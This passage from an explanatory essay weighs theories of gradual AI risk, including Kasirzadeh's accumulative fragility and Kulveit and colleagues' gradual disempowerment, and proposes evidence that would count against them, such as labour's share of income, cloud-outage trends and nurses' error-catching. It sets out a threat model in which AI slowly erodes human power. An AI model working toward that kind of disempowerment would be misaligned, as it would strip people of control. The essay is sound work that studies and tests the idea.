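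This criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. But they do not show that the companies would usually win. The EU's ban on nudification apps took effect within a year of the scandal over Grok's images, so governments can act against a harmful use of AI. That harm was sudden and easy to see, however, so it is a poor test of how governments would respond to a slow one.

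### What would count against a claim of gradual harm

A claim of gradual harm is hard to test if every outcome seems to fit it. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to need people less, and answer to them less, as AI does more of the work. It would count against this prediction if AI took over much of a country's work and wages stayed near 60% of national income, or if wages fell sharply but voters could still remove governments and win rules that cost AI companies money. Strong economic growth would not help settle the question, because relative disempowerment could happen during a boom.

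If Kasirzadeh is right that society is becoming more fragile, shocks of a similar size should do more damage over time. If cloud failures like the AWS outage of October 2025 disrupted fewer services and ended sooner each time, even as companies used more AI, that would be evidence against growing fragility, at least in digital services. The claim that nurses in the hospitals were losing their skills would look wrong if they caught as many of the model's errors in the fifth year as in the first.

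Timing is a harder problem, because supporters of either account can always say the decline has not started yet. Kasirzadeh deliberately puts no dates on her diagram of how the risk grows. Researchers could make such claims easier to test by publishing a dated prediction, such as that wages will fall below half of American national income by 2035. If that did not happen, they would have reason to be less confident in the theory behind it.
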